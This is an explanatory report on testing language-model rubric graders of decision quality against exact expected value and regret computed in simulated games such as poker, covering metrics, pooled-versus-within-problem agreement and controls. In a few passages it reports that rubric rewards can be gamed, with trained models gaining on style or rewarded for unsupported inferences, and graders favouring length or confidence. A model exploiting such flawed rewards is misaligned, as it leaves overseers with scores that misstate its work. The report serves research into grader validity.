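# Testing decision-quality rubric graders against exact expected value in simulated decisions

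## Decision quality, rubric graders and expected value

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. The idea comes from decision analysis, which uses probability and explicitly stated aims to work out what someone should do under uncertainty. A rubric grader is a language model that scores a decision and the reasons for it against written criteria. AI developers use such graders to evaluate other language models and, increasingly, to train them. Decision analysis offers ready-made criteria for grading decisions, such as whether the agent framed the problem sensibly, considered real alternatives, used the relevant information and reasoned soundly.

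Most decisions have no firm standard to check a grader's scores against, but those in games and simulators do. In poker, inventory control and bandit problems (repeated choices between options whose payoffs the agent has to learn), a program can compute or closely approximate the expected value of each action, which is its average payoff over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Researchers can compare a grader's scores with these values to test whether the scores identify good decisions.

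### Good decisions and good results

In their textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas call the difference between a decision and its outcome the most important distinction in the field. In their view, a decision's quality depends only on the thought and analysis behind it, so a good decision remains good even if it turns out badly. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives an example of a bad decision that turned out well. Someone saves no money for years, but no large bill arrives until the day after they receive an inheritance, when a tree falls on their car.

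The distinction also matters in practice because results can take years to arrive. A University of Tulsa (2016) text on good decisions also points out that a manager normally sees only the results of the chosen alternative, so even a good result can't show that the choice was the best one. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, adds that a record of outcomes leaves out what the agent knew. A choice that made sense given the agent's information can score badly against outcomes that arose under different information, and a choice that made no sense can score well. People still often judge decisions by their results, a habit called outcome bias.

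Results are still relevant. The Decision Education Foundation also makes the factual claim that consistently better decisions lead, on average, to consistently better outcomes. If this is true, repeating a decision enough times will show which choice was better, and the repetitions are unnecessary when a program can calculate the average exactly.

### The decision quality chain

Decision analysts break a decision into six elements, which Spetzler, Winter and Meyer list in *Decision Quality* (2016): an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. Howard and Abbas use the same six under slightly different names.

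The frame specifies the problem, including what there is to decide. Alternatives are what the decision maker can do, information is what the decision maker knows or believes but cannot control, and values are what the decision maker wants. Spetzler and colleagues call these three together the decision basis. Reasoning combines them to reach a best choice, and commitment turns that choice into an action. For Howard and Abbas, an alternative must be wholly under the decision maker's control, so applying for a job is an alternative but getting the job is not. Doing nothing is always an alternative.

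The six elements form a chain because a decision is no better than its weakest element. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) is a one-page tool for rating each element from 0% to 100% before deciding. It defines 100% as the point where further improvement would not be worth the resources required. A choice of breakfast can therefore reach 100% after a few seconds' thought, and a grader applying this scale would not give extra marks for every additional paragraph of analysis.

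Cheraghi, Bratvold and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition*, built a simulator of an energy company that divides its investment budget each year among oil and gas, renewables and CO₂ reduction. They then trained an investment policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They used the chain to rate their own framework, giving it an "indicative" score on each element.

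| Element | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 80% | Clear problem and scope, but no real company helped to set them |
| Alternatives | 50% | 231 ways to split the budget, but no way to hold money back, sell assets or fund other sectors |
| Information | 60% | Explicit models of the main uncertainties, but simple ones, with regulation and energy demand missing |
| Values | 85% | Three objectives in money terms, with explicit weights |
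| Reasoning | 80% | A well-established method, with tests against simpler strategies |
| Commitment | 40% | No actual decision maker and no plan for carrying the policy out |

The reasons are sensible, but another rater could accept all of them and write 70% where these authors wrote 80%. The overall score also depends on how one combines the individual scores. Frame, alternatives, information and reasoning average 67.5%, but under the weakest-link rule the same four score 50%. Cheraghi and colleagues call alternatives "arguably the weakest link" even though commitment scored lower, presumably because they think a research study doesn't have to commit anyone to anything.

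Their paper also ran each investment policy through the same 1,000 simulated futures and averaged the reward. The learned policy earned 11.26, putting everything into renewables earned 9.91, and an equal split earned 9.38. The paper doesn't connect these rewards to the percentages, which rate the framework as a whole rather than the policies inside it. Connecting them would require scoring the case for each policy on the chain and checking whether the scores ranked the policies in the same order as the rewards. The reference would still be approximate, because a learned policy may not be the best possible one.

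These rubrics score frame, alternatives, information and reasoning, but leave out values and commitment. In a simulator, the payoff rule sets the values. The agent doesn't decide whether chips are worth having, and the expected-value calculation already assumes that twice as many chips are twice as good. There is also no follow-through to score, since a move takes effect as soon as the agent submits it. Both omissions would matter more outside a simulator, where, for example, an adviser can reason well towards something the client does not want.

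### From criteria to a score

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The slider scale is analytic. An atomic rubric could include the question "Does the response compare at least two available actions?" Some rubrics assess only the final answer, and others assess the steps leading to it because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic.

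Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe the basic operation. A prompt gives the grading model the original question, the response and one criterion, and the model answers true or false. A true verdict earns the response the criterion's weight and a false one earns nothing. The simplest way to combine the verdicts, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, is to take the fraction of criteria that the response passes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted version:

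$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They set the weights by label: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried giving the grading model the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the model. That version did best overall in their experiments, but it hides how the criteria are combined.

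The weights given to a rubric's criteria can decide which response scores higher. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a travel-planning example in which one set of weights favours the first of two responses by 0.70 to 0.30 and another favours the second by the same margin, though both sets are consistent with the written rubric. When criteria conflicted in this way, graders without a reasoning step tended to favour the response that met more of them, although the rubric did not include that rule.

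### Why developers want these scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for a mathematics problem with a known solution or code with tests to pass. Medical advice and most business or policy decisions have no such answer key. For these, a rubric turns a judgement about quality into a number that a training algorithm can use. The practice is now common enough to be reviewed as a field of its own. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability as one of the method's advantages, because a developer can see which criteria a response failed, which a preference score alone does not show.

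Gunjal and colleagues trained a model by having it write 16 responses to each prompt. A grader scored the responses against a rubric of 7 to 20 items written for that prompt, and the algorithm adjusted the model towards those that scored above the rest of their group. Such training therefore depends on how the grader ranks different responses to the same problem. Compared with training on a grader's direct 1-to-10 ratings, the method brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

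The first of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which physicians wrote. The smaller gain was measured against an answer key. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each prompt, and a four-element rubric that applies the same criteria to every decision is closer to the fixed list. Rubrics also worked better when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer, so part of the benefit came from having something like an answer key. Models trained with those rubrics scored 35.9% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer.

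*Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". In its training run, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before falling back. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) documents a worse case, in which a response that drew an unsupported inference earned a higher reward than one that kept to the evidence, so a model trained on that reward learns to draw the inference.

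Developers usually check a grader by comparing it with people. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a grader's scores for reasoning and those of expert annotators on 100 tasks, but the grader's prompt included the correct verdict and a model line of reasoning, which a grader of open decisions would not have. Comparing graders with one another can miss errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) examined the most confident errors of two cheap models built for giving verdicts. More than 85% of the verdicts from a group of ordinary language-model judges repeated those errors, compared with about half expected if errors were independent. Human raters may also share some of the graders' tastes, so a reference that involves no rater is appealing.

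### Expected value, regret and the optimal policy

One poker decision is enough to define that reference. The pot holds 100 chips and an opponent bets 50. The player can call, putting in 50 to see who has the better hand, or fold and give up the pot. No further betting can follow. Suppose that, against all the hands with which this opponent would bet, the player wins 30% of the time. A winning call gains 150, the pot plus the bet, and a losing one costs 50:

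$$EV(\text{call}) = 0.3 \times 150 - 0.7 \times 50 = +10$$

Folding is worth 0, since the chips already in the pot belong to neither player. Calling is the better decision, even though it loses seven times in ten.

The 30% is the probability given what the player knows. A spectator who could see both hands would arrive at a different number, and grading the player by that number would reintroduce hindsight.

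The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) rightly warns against judging a poker play by whether it won the hand, but then describes the correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, "even if that is only 51%". This is wrong because the correct decision also depends on the size of the payoffs. A player who waited for a 51% chance of winning would fold here and give up 10 chips on average. The rule also fails if it means choosing between calling and folding by which is more likely to win the pot. Folding never wins the pot, so the rule would recommend calling even with a 20% chance of winning, which loses 10 chips on average.

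An optimal policy picks an action with the highest expected value in every situation the simulator can produce. For this pot and this bet, calling breaks even when $150p = 50(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.25$, so the player should call with a better chance than 25% and fold with a worse one. At exactly 25%, both actions are optimal. Helzner notes that expected-utility theory in general allows several best actions and gives no rule for choosing among them. A grader's reference should therefore not treat a single move as correct and every other move as an error.

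Regret avoids that difficulty, and it also separates small mistakes from large ones. It is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the agent took:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing optimally from then on. The last condition keeps a blunder on the next move from counting against this one. In the example the call has a regret of 0 and the fold a regret of 10. Regret in this sense is a computed quantity and has nothing to do with the feeling, for which Howard and Abbas see no place in the life of a person committed to good decisions.

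Observing results is a poor substitute for calculating expected value, because people outside a casino rarely face the same decision often enough to distinguish a good call from a break-even one. The two possible results of the call are 200 chips apart, which gives a standard deviation of $200\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}$, or about 92. The average of $n$ calls then has a standard error of $92/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes roughly 320 repetitions before a 95% interval around an average of +10 excludes zero. Even then, the interval would include zero about half the time, because the observed average will fall below +10 about half the time. The player would need about 660 repetitions for an 80% chance of excluding zero.

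Suppose two agents face this call and explain their decisions, and a grader marks one yes-or-no criterion for each of the four elements. The first agent sets out the stakes, considers both calling and folding, estimates a 30% chance of winning, and folds because a 70% chance of losing seems too high. It meets the criteria for frame, alternatives and information but fails reasoning. The second agent writes only that 30% is more than the 25% it needs, and calls. It meets the criteria for information and reasoning, but a strict grader fails it on the other two because it never spelled them out. With equal weights, the fold scores 0.75 and the call 0.50, so the worse decision gets the higher score. The order reverses under the weights of Gunjal and colleagues if reasoning is classed as essential, information as important and the other two as optional, with the fold scoring 0.57 and the call 0.74.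 Under the weakest-link rule, both score zero.

The example is invented, but *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a real experiment. On a task that required a series of decisions about when to intervene, a language-model judge ranked first the system that did worst against an oracle, a stand-in for the right decisions that the researchers had defined. They attribute this to the system's fluent answers, which prescribed too much but did well with a judge that favored length and confidence. The result covers one family of judges on one task, and it depends on how well the oracle was defined. A simulator with exact expected values removes that dependence, so one can test directly whether the grader gives higher scores to decisions with lower regret.

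## How to measure agreement between a rubric score and expected value

To run this test, researchers draw decision problems from a simulator and collect several responses to each one. Each response contains an action and the reasons for it. A program called a solver computes the expected value of each action, which gives the regret of each response. The grader scores each response against the rubric after reading the problem and the response, but without seeing the regret. The researchers then check whether responses with lower regret tend to get higher scores.

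*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that errors by weak models are easier to detect than errors by strong ones, partly because weak models make surface-level mistakes such as contradicting themselves. A grader will therefore tend to look better on a mixture of strong and weak agents than on repeated attempts by one agent. Repeated attempts are the fairer test of a grader intended for training, because training compares one model's responses with one another. If all the responses to a problem choose the same action, their regrets are equal and the problem provides no evidence of whether the grader ranks actions correctly. Researchers who drop such problems should report how many they dropped.

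One grader, with one prompt and one scale, should score all the responses to a problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 language-model graders on essays marked from 0 to 1000. Their severity differed by as much as 219 points, although their correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. If a harsh grader scored one response and a lenient grader scored the next, the ranking would partly reflect the difference in severity. The numbers attached to a rubric's levels also affect the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept the descriptions of the levels. After the scores were converted back, they often differed from the originals by more than the graders' ordinary variation between runs.

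### Rank correlation, pairwise accuracy and selection regret

Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same things in the same order. Kendall's version looks at every pair of responses to a problem. A pair is concordant if the response with lower regret has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. The simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs and $N$ is the number of all pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and around 0 for random scores. Averaging it over problems gives a measure of within-problem agreement.

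Ties complicate this measurement because a rubric with four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can produce only five different scores. A common variant of Kendall's statistic adjusts for ties but is undefined when every response gets the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied this problem in automatic metrics for machine translation. In practice, researchers left the undefined cases out of the average, so a metric's average correlation could rise if it gave tied scores wherever the ranking was hard. The paper showed that rounding one leading metric's scores into a few buckets greatly raised its correlation.

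They proposed pairwise accuracy with ties, which is the share of pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as equal:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T}{N}$$

where $T$ is the number of pairs tied in both lists. In their example, the true scores of six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gets the four zeros right and swaps the last two, so it misjudges one pair of 15. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks six genuine ties. The adjusted Kendall statistic rates them almost equally, at 0.78 and 0.77, while pairwise accuracy gives 0.93 and 0.60.

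When the reference is regret, it is better to report pairs with equal regret separately. Two poker players who both call in the same situation have exactly the same regret, even if one explains the call well and the other badly. A rubric that covers reasoning should score them differently, but pairwise accuracy with ties would count that difference as an error. For pairs with different regrets, a tied score can count as half right, because someone using the scores would have to choose at random.

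Selection regret is the regret of the response that the grader ranks first, averaged over the top responses if several tie. It takes account of how much a mistake costs. Preferring a regret of 1 to a regret of 0 hardly matters, and preferring a regret of 50 matters a lot, but rank correlation treats them alike. Selection regret is easiest to interpret next to what a random choice and a perfect choice would achieve:

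$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{grader}}}{R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{best}}}$$

Each $R$ is the average regret over all problems. Recovery is 0% when the grader does only as well as picking at random and 100% when it always picks the best available response. That response may still have a large regret if none of the agents found a good action. Problems with large stakes will dominate these averages unless the researchers first put the regrets on a common scale.

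### When pooled agreement misleads

Suppose a grader gives eight responses scores out of 10. Four responses answer an easy problem, with regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all four score 8. The other four answer a hard problem, with regrets of 20, 21, 22 and 23, and all four score 4. The Pearson correlation between scores and regrets is about −0.99. This looks almost perfect, because a good grader should give higher scores to responses with lower regret.

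Yet the scores only distinguish the easy problem from the hard one. All 12 within-problem pairs have tied scores, which gives 50% accuracy if ties count as half right. The average selection regret is 1.5 on the easy problem and 21.5 on the hard one, exactly what a random choice would give, so recovery is 0%.

A pooled correlation has two parts, one from differences between problems and one from differences within them:

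$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_R)}$$

Here $B_S$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between problems, and $B_R$ is the same share for regret. In the example, $B_S$ is 1 and $B_R$ is about 0.99, so the second part is zero and the correlation equals the first part.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined a real counterpart in machine translation, a metric that uses only the source sentence and so gives every translation of it the same score. On English-to-German data, its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of several that did use the translations. Its average correlation among translations of the same sentence was zero. It still scored 0.429 on pairwise accuracy with ties, because human raters rated 42.9% of the pairs as equal. Studies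 that report this statistic should therefore also report what a constant score would achieve.

Dilanni and Deutsch recommend calculating the difference in score between each pair of responses to the same item, then correlating these differences with the corresponding differences in the reference. This uses all the data at once without comparing responses to different items. However, a single extreme value can distort the correlation, and a simulator in which one bad move can lose everything will produce extreme values.

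### The same problem with real graders

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference ratings.

The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. Putting these figures into the formula above shows that differences between responses to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47.

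The scores were correspondingly weak as a guide to choosing a response. GPT-5 picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%. It used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied in about two-thirds of comparisons. When the scores differed, the better response scored higher 67.6% of the time. With ties included and counted as half right, the figure is 55.2%.

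Asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in smaller trials where a grader compared every pair among four responses, direct comparison lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 trial had only 40 prompts. Rescaling the scores did not help, because a transformation that keeps their order does not change which response is chosen.

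The mix of responses strongly affected both measures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the grader was no better at separating the original four responses.

Some graders rank within prompts much better than others. Landesberg tried five graders on 500 of the prompts. The pooled correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation for all five, but both varied widely. GPT-5.2 had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding figures were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%.

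The reference ratings in the main experiment are a stand-in for quality. Landesberg's additional test on 512 mathematics problems is closer to a simulator, because each of the 32 responses to a problem was objectively right or wrong. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and the recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer together than in the main experiment because only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. Pooled agreement therefore depends partly on which problems researchers choose, and a simulator lets them choose any mixture.

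Responses to the same problem are not independent observations, so margins of error should come from resampling whole problems, as Landesberg's do. Ignoring this kind of dependence can make noise look statistically significant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in repeated samples of 100 pairs, with each pair judged by ten graders. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated every grader's vote as independent, and in 52% when it counted each pair once.

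### A grader that solves the problem itself

High within-problem agreement would not prove that the rubric works. In the poker example from the previous section, calling was worth 10 chips and folding was worth nothing. A grader that can calculate this could give every call a high score and every fold a low one without applying any of the criteria. Its scores would agree with regret only because it did the calculation. Developers want rubrics mainly for decisions with no answer to compute, where this ability would not help.

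*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. Among 100 model solutions, those with correct final answers satisfied more of the rubric, and the paper concludes that the scores are "meaningful indicators of reasoning quality". The same pattern would appear if the grader had recognized the correct answers and marked the reasoning generously. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Its graders were lenient towards solutions that reached a correct result or followed a plausible approach, and in two of the cases it describes, the grader named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark.

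Whether checking an answer requires the ability to find it depends on the task. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a matrix product takes essentially the same knowledge as computing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were generally better at checking the kinds of problems they were better at solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking can still be easier than solving, because models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems correctly more often than they had produced correct steps.

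Confirming that an action is best is probably more like the matrix product, because it requires working out what the alternatives are worth. But a grader can still detect that an argument leaves out the size of the pot without determining whether to call, and a decision-quality rubric is supposed to provide this kind of checking.

The grader's own mistakes can help distinguish the two explanations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they gave credit for wrong answers that matched their own. Researchers can therefore have the grader solve every problem in a separate session, then examine its rubric scores on the problems it got wrong. If those scores still favor actions with lower regret, something other than the grader's own solution is producing the agreement. If they favor the grader's mistaken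 choice, the rubric is adding little to that solution.

### Controls for the grader's own solution

The most obvious way to test whether a grader is simply marking the choice is to hide the action. If the grader sees only the reasons and its scores still rank the responses by regret, it can't simply be marking the choice. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly removes the final answer from each response to a multiple-choice question before a grader scores the reasoning. But its grader still receives the correct answer, so it can mark the reasoning by whether it seems to lead there. In decision problems, good reasons also usually reveal the choice. Anyone who reads that a player has a 30% chance of winning and needs 25% to break even knows that the player called. Researchers should check whether another model can guess the hidden action, because if it can, this control provides little evidence.

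The reverse control hides the reasons and leaves the action. If the scores still rank responses equally well, the written reasoning did not improve the ranking. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports this comparison for ten graders, which judged answers first without and then with the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. A strong grader can thus get useful information from reasoning that misleads a weak one, although reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, made all the graders more likely to accept wrong answers.

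Their results on easy arithmetic problems also show that raw agreement can mislead. In that set, 94% of the answers were correct. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it reached that accuracy by accepting 99% of the answers. Raw agreement would similarly overrate a lenient grader in a simulator where most responses choose the best action.

A crossed design combines good and bad actions with good and bad explanations, which in practice tend to go together. In the poker example it produces four responses:

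| Action | Explanation | Regret | Score for the action alone | Score for the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 30% is more than the 25% needed | 0 | High | High |
| Call | The player is due a win after three losses | 0 | High | Low |
| Fold | 30% is more than the 25% needed | 10 | Low | High |
| Fold | The player is due another loss after three losses | 10 | Low | Low |

The last two columns show how a grader would score the responses if it looked only at the action or only at the explanation. A real grader may use both, and the average differences between rows show how much it relies on each. The third response's explanation argues for calling, so a grader might reasonably mark it down for inconsistency. One solution is to change a single input, so that the player misreads a 30% chance as 20%, reasons correctly from that and folds. The score for information should then fall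 while the score for reasoning stays the same.

A crossed set is built so that explanation quality and regret are unrelated. A grader that scored explanations perfectly and ignored actions would therefore show no agreement with regret on that set, and this would not count against it. The crossed set is useful for finding what affects the score, but agreement between scores and regret should be measured on the original responses.

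As a simple baseline, researchers can score each response by its word count and calculate the same statistics. If the grader does no better than word count, there is no evidence that its criteria add anything. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested for verbosity bias by adding harmless padding to responses. The bias rate was 0.547 for the smallest of the paper's eight main graders and about 0.13 for the best.

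Other baselines use even less information. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric alone, with no response attached, predicted graders' verdicts better than chance. In Rao's study of verdict-giving models, always predicting the same rating matched 60.0% of human labels on one set of chatbot replies, more than any of the three ordinary language-model graders. On another set, predictions based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%, and no grader did significantly better. A simulator also needs a baseline that always prefers the same action. If calling is right in 80% of the sampled poker problems, a grader that always prefers calls will seem skilled, even when agreement is measured within each problem.

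The most direct control asks whether the criteria predict regret beyond what the grader's own solution predicts. In a separate session, the grader estimates the value of every action, and these estimates imply a regret for each response. A regression then compares the two sources of information:

$$R_{pi} = \alpha_p + \gamma\,\hat{R}_{pi} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k\, c_{kpi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

$R_{pi}$ is the true regret of response $i$ to problem $p$, $\hat{R}_{pi}$ is the regret implied by the grader's estimates, and $c_{kpi}$ is the response's score on criterion $k$. The term $\alpha_p$ removes differences in difficulty between problems, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is the residual. If the criteria contain information beyond $\hat{R}_{pi}$, adding them should improve predictions on problems not used to fit the equation.

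A single attempt at solving a problem is an imperfect measure of what the grader can work out, so the criteria might appear useful only because they capture ability that the attempt missed. Averaging several attempts reduces this risk. The four criteria may also be too similar to separate. All the criteria in *Brittlebench* correlated with one another at 0.9 or above, and its analysis used a single overall score instead.

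A grader's overall score may not follow from its scores on the individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which the criterion scores explained 74% of the variance in one grader's overall verdicts and 10% in another's. For the second grader, a correlation between the overall score and regret would be very weak evidence about the rubric.

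### Why agreement between graders is not enough

Checking whether several graders agree takes less work than using the solver, but it works only if the graders make different mistakes. Rao tested two models that give verdicts without writing any reasoning and three ordinary language models that reason first. On all seven sets of material with graded scales, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, the first verdict-only model and the three ordinary graders had an average agreement of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

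The ordinary graders also repeated the first model's confident errors 96.0% of the time and the second model's 86.5% of the time. If the graders' errors were independent of the models', the rate would be about half. More expensive graders from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

Some of these apparent errors may not be real. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of the first model's 72 most confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Computed regret would show whether the model was wrong in such cases.

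The cost of shared errors can be expressed as a number of independent graders. If $n$ graders have an average error correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten graders with an average correlation of 0.206 were worth 3.51. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found higher correlations, which left nine graders worth about two. Asking them to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.456 and an effective number of 1.94.

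Asking one grader repeatedly helps even less. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, Yang and colleagues found error correlations between repeated verdicts of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Their main example is the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose only from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with a majority of five. This is a poor example because the model is right less than half the time, so five votes with independent errors would be expected to lower its accuracy to about 0.43. More convincingly, predictions of majority-vote accuracy for these graders on LLMBar were off by a median of 0.078 when they assumed independent errors and by 0.008 when they used the measured correlation.

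Consistency is also a poor sign of accuracy. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, repeated checks of the same solutions gave the same rubric verdict 98.3% of the time, but a grader with a stable bias could be just as consistent. Yang and colleagues found that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger graders, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the two responses.

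They also recommend keeping the raw outputs and recording every failure to read a score. In their own experiment, accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 when pairs of graders debated their verdicts. But their program counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first response and did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. A study of regret could have the same problem if its program silently replaced unreadable scores with a default value.

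## Poker: scores for reasoning compared with solver values and chips won

Solvers can compute the values of poker actions, and graders can score a language model's explanations of its poker decisions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a solver and a rubric grader in the same game. They did not compare the grader's scores with the solver's values decision by decision, but their tables allow a rough comparison between scores and chips won.

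### How a solver values an action

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot, receive one card, and play a single round of betting with one-chip bets. Leduc hold'em has six cards, two of each rank, and a second round of betting after the dealer turns up a shared card. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) counts 12 information states in Kuhn poker and 936 in Leduc. An information state is everything a player knows when choosing an action, so one state covers every card the opponent might hold.

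Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. The pot now holds three chips and a call costs one. The opponent has either the jack, which loses to the queen, or the king, which beats it. If $p$ is the chance of a jack, then

$$EV(\text{call}) = 3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$$

and folding is worth 0. The two cards are equally likely before the bet, but the bet itself is evidence if the opponent bets more often with one card than with the other.

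| How the opponent bets | Chance of a jack | Value of calling | Regret of calling | Regret of folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, with either card | 50% | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three times as often with the king | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only with the king | 0% | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The player sees the same card and the same bet in every row, but the best action changes with the opponent's strategy. An action's expected value is therefore undefined unless that strategy is specified.

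Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) finds strategies for both players together. The program begins with both players choosing at random. In each round of self-play, it works out how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total:

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_t(a) - u_t(\sigma_t)\right]$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in round $t$ and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is the value of the current mix. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. These totals are known as regrets in CFR, but they compare an action with the current mix, while regret as defined earlier compares it with the best action. "Counterfactual" refers to the weight on each difference, which is the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would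 lead to that state if the player did everything possible to reach it.

In the first round of Kuhn poker, the opponent bets half the time with either card, so calling with the queen is worth +1 and folding is worth 0. An even mix of the two is worth 0.5. Before weighting, calling is 0.5 better than the mix and folding is 0.5 worse, so the player always calls in the next round. Bluffing with the jack now loses a chip every time, so the opponent starts to bluff less, which makes calling less attractive. Both players keep adjusting to each other, but the averages of their strategies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

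The program can then hold the average strategies fixed and work backwards from the end of the game. For each information state, it averages the value of each action over the opponent's possible cards, weighted by how likely each card is after the betting so far. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) solved five small games with CFR+, a faster version of the method. A perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff against their solutions, so the values are practically exact for grading.

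### When several actions are equally good

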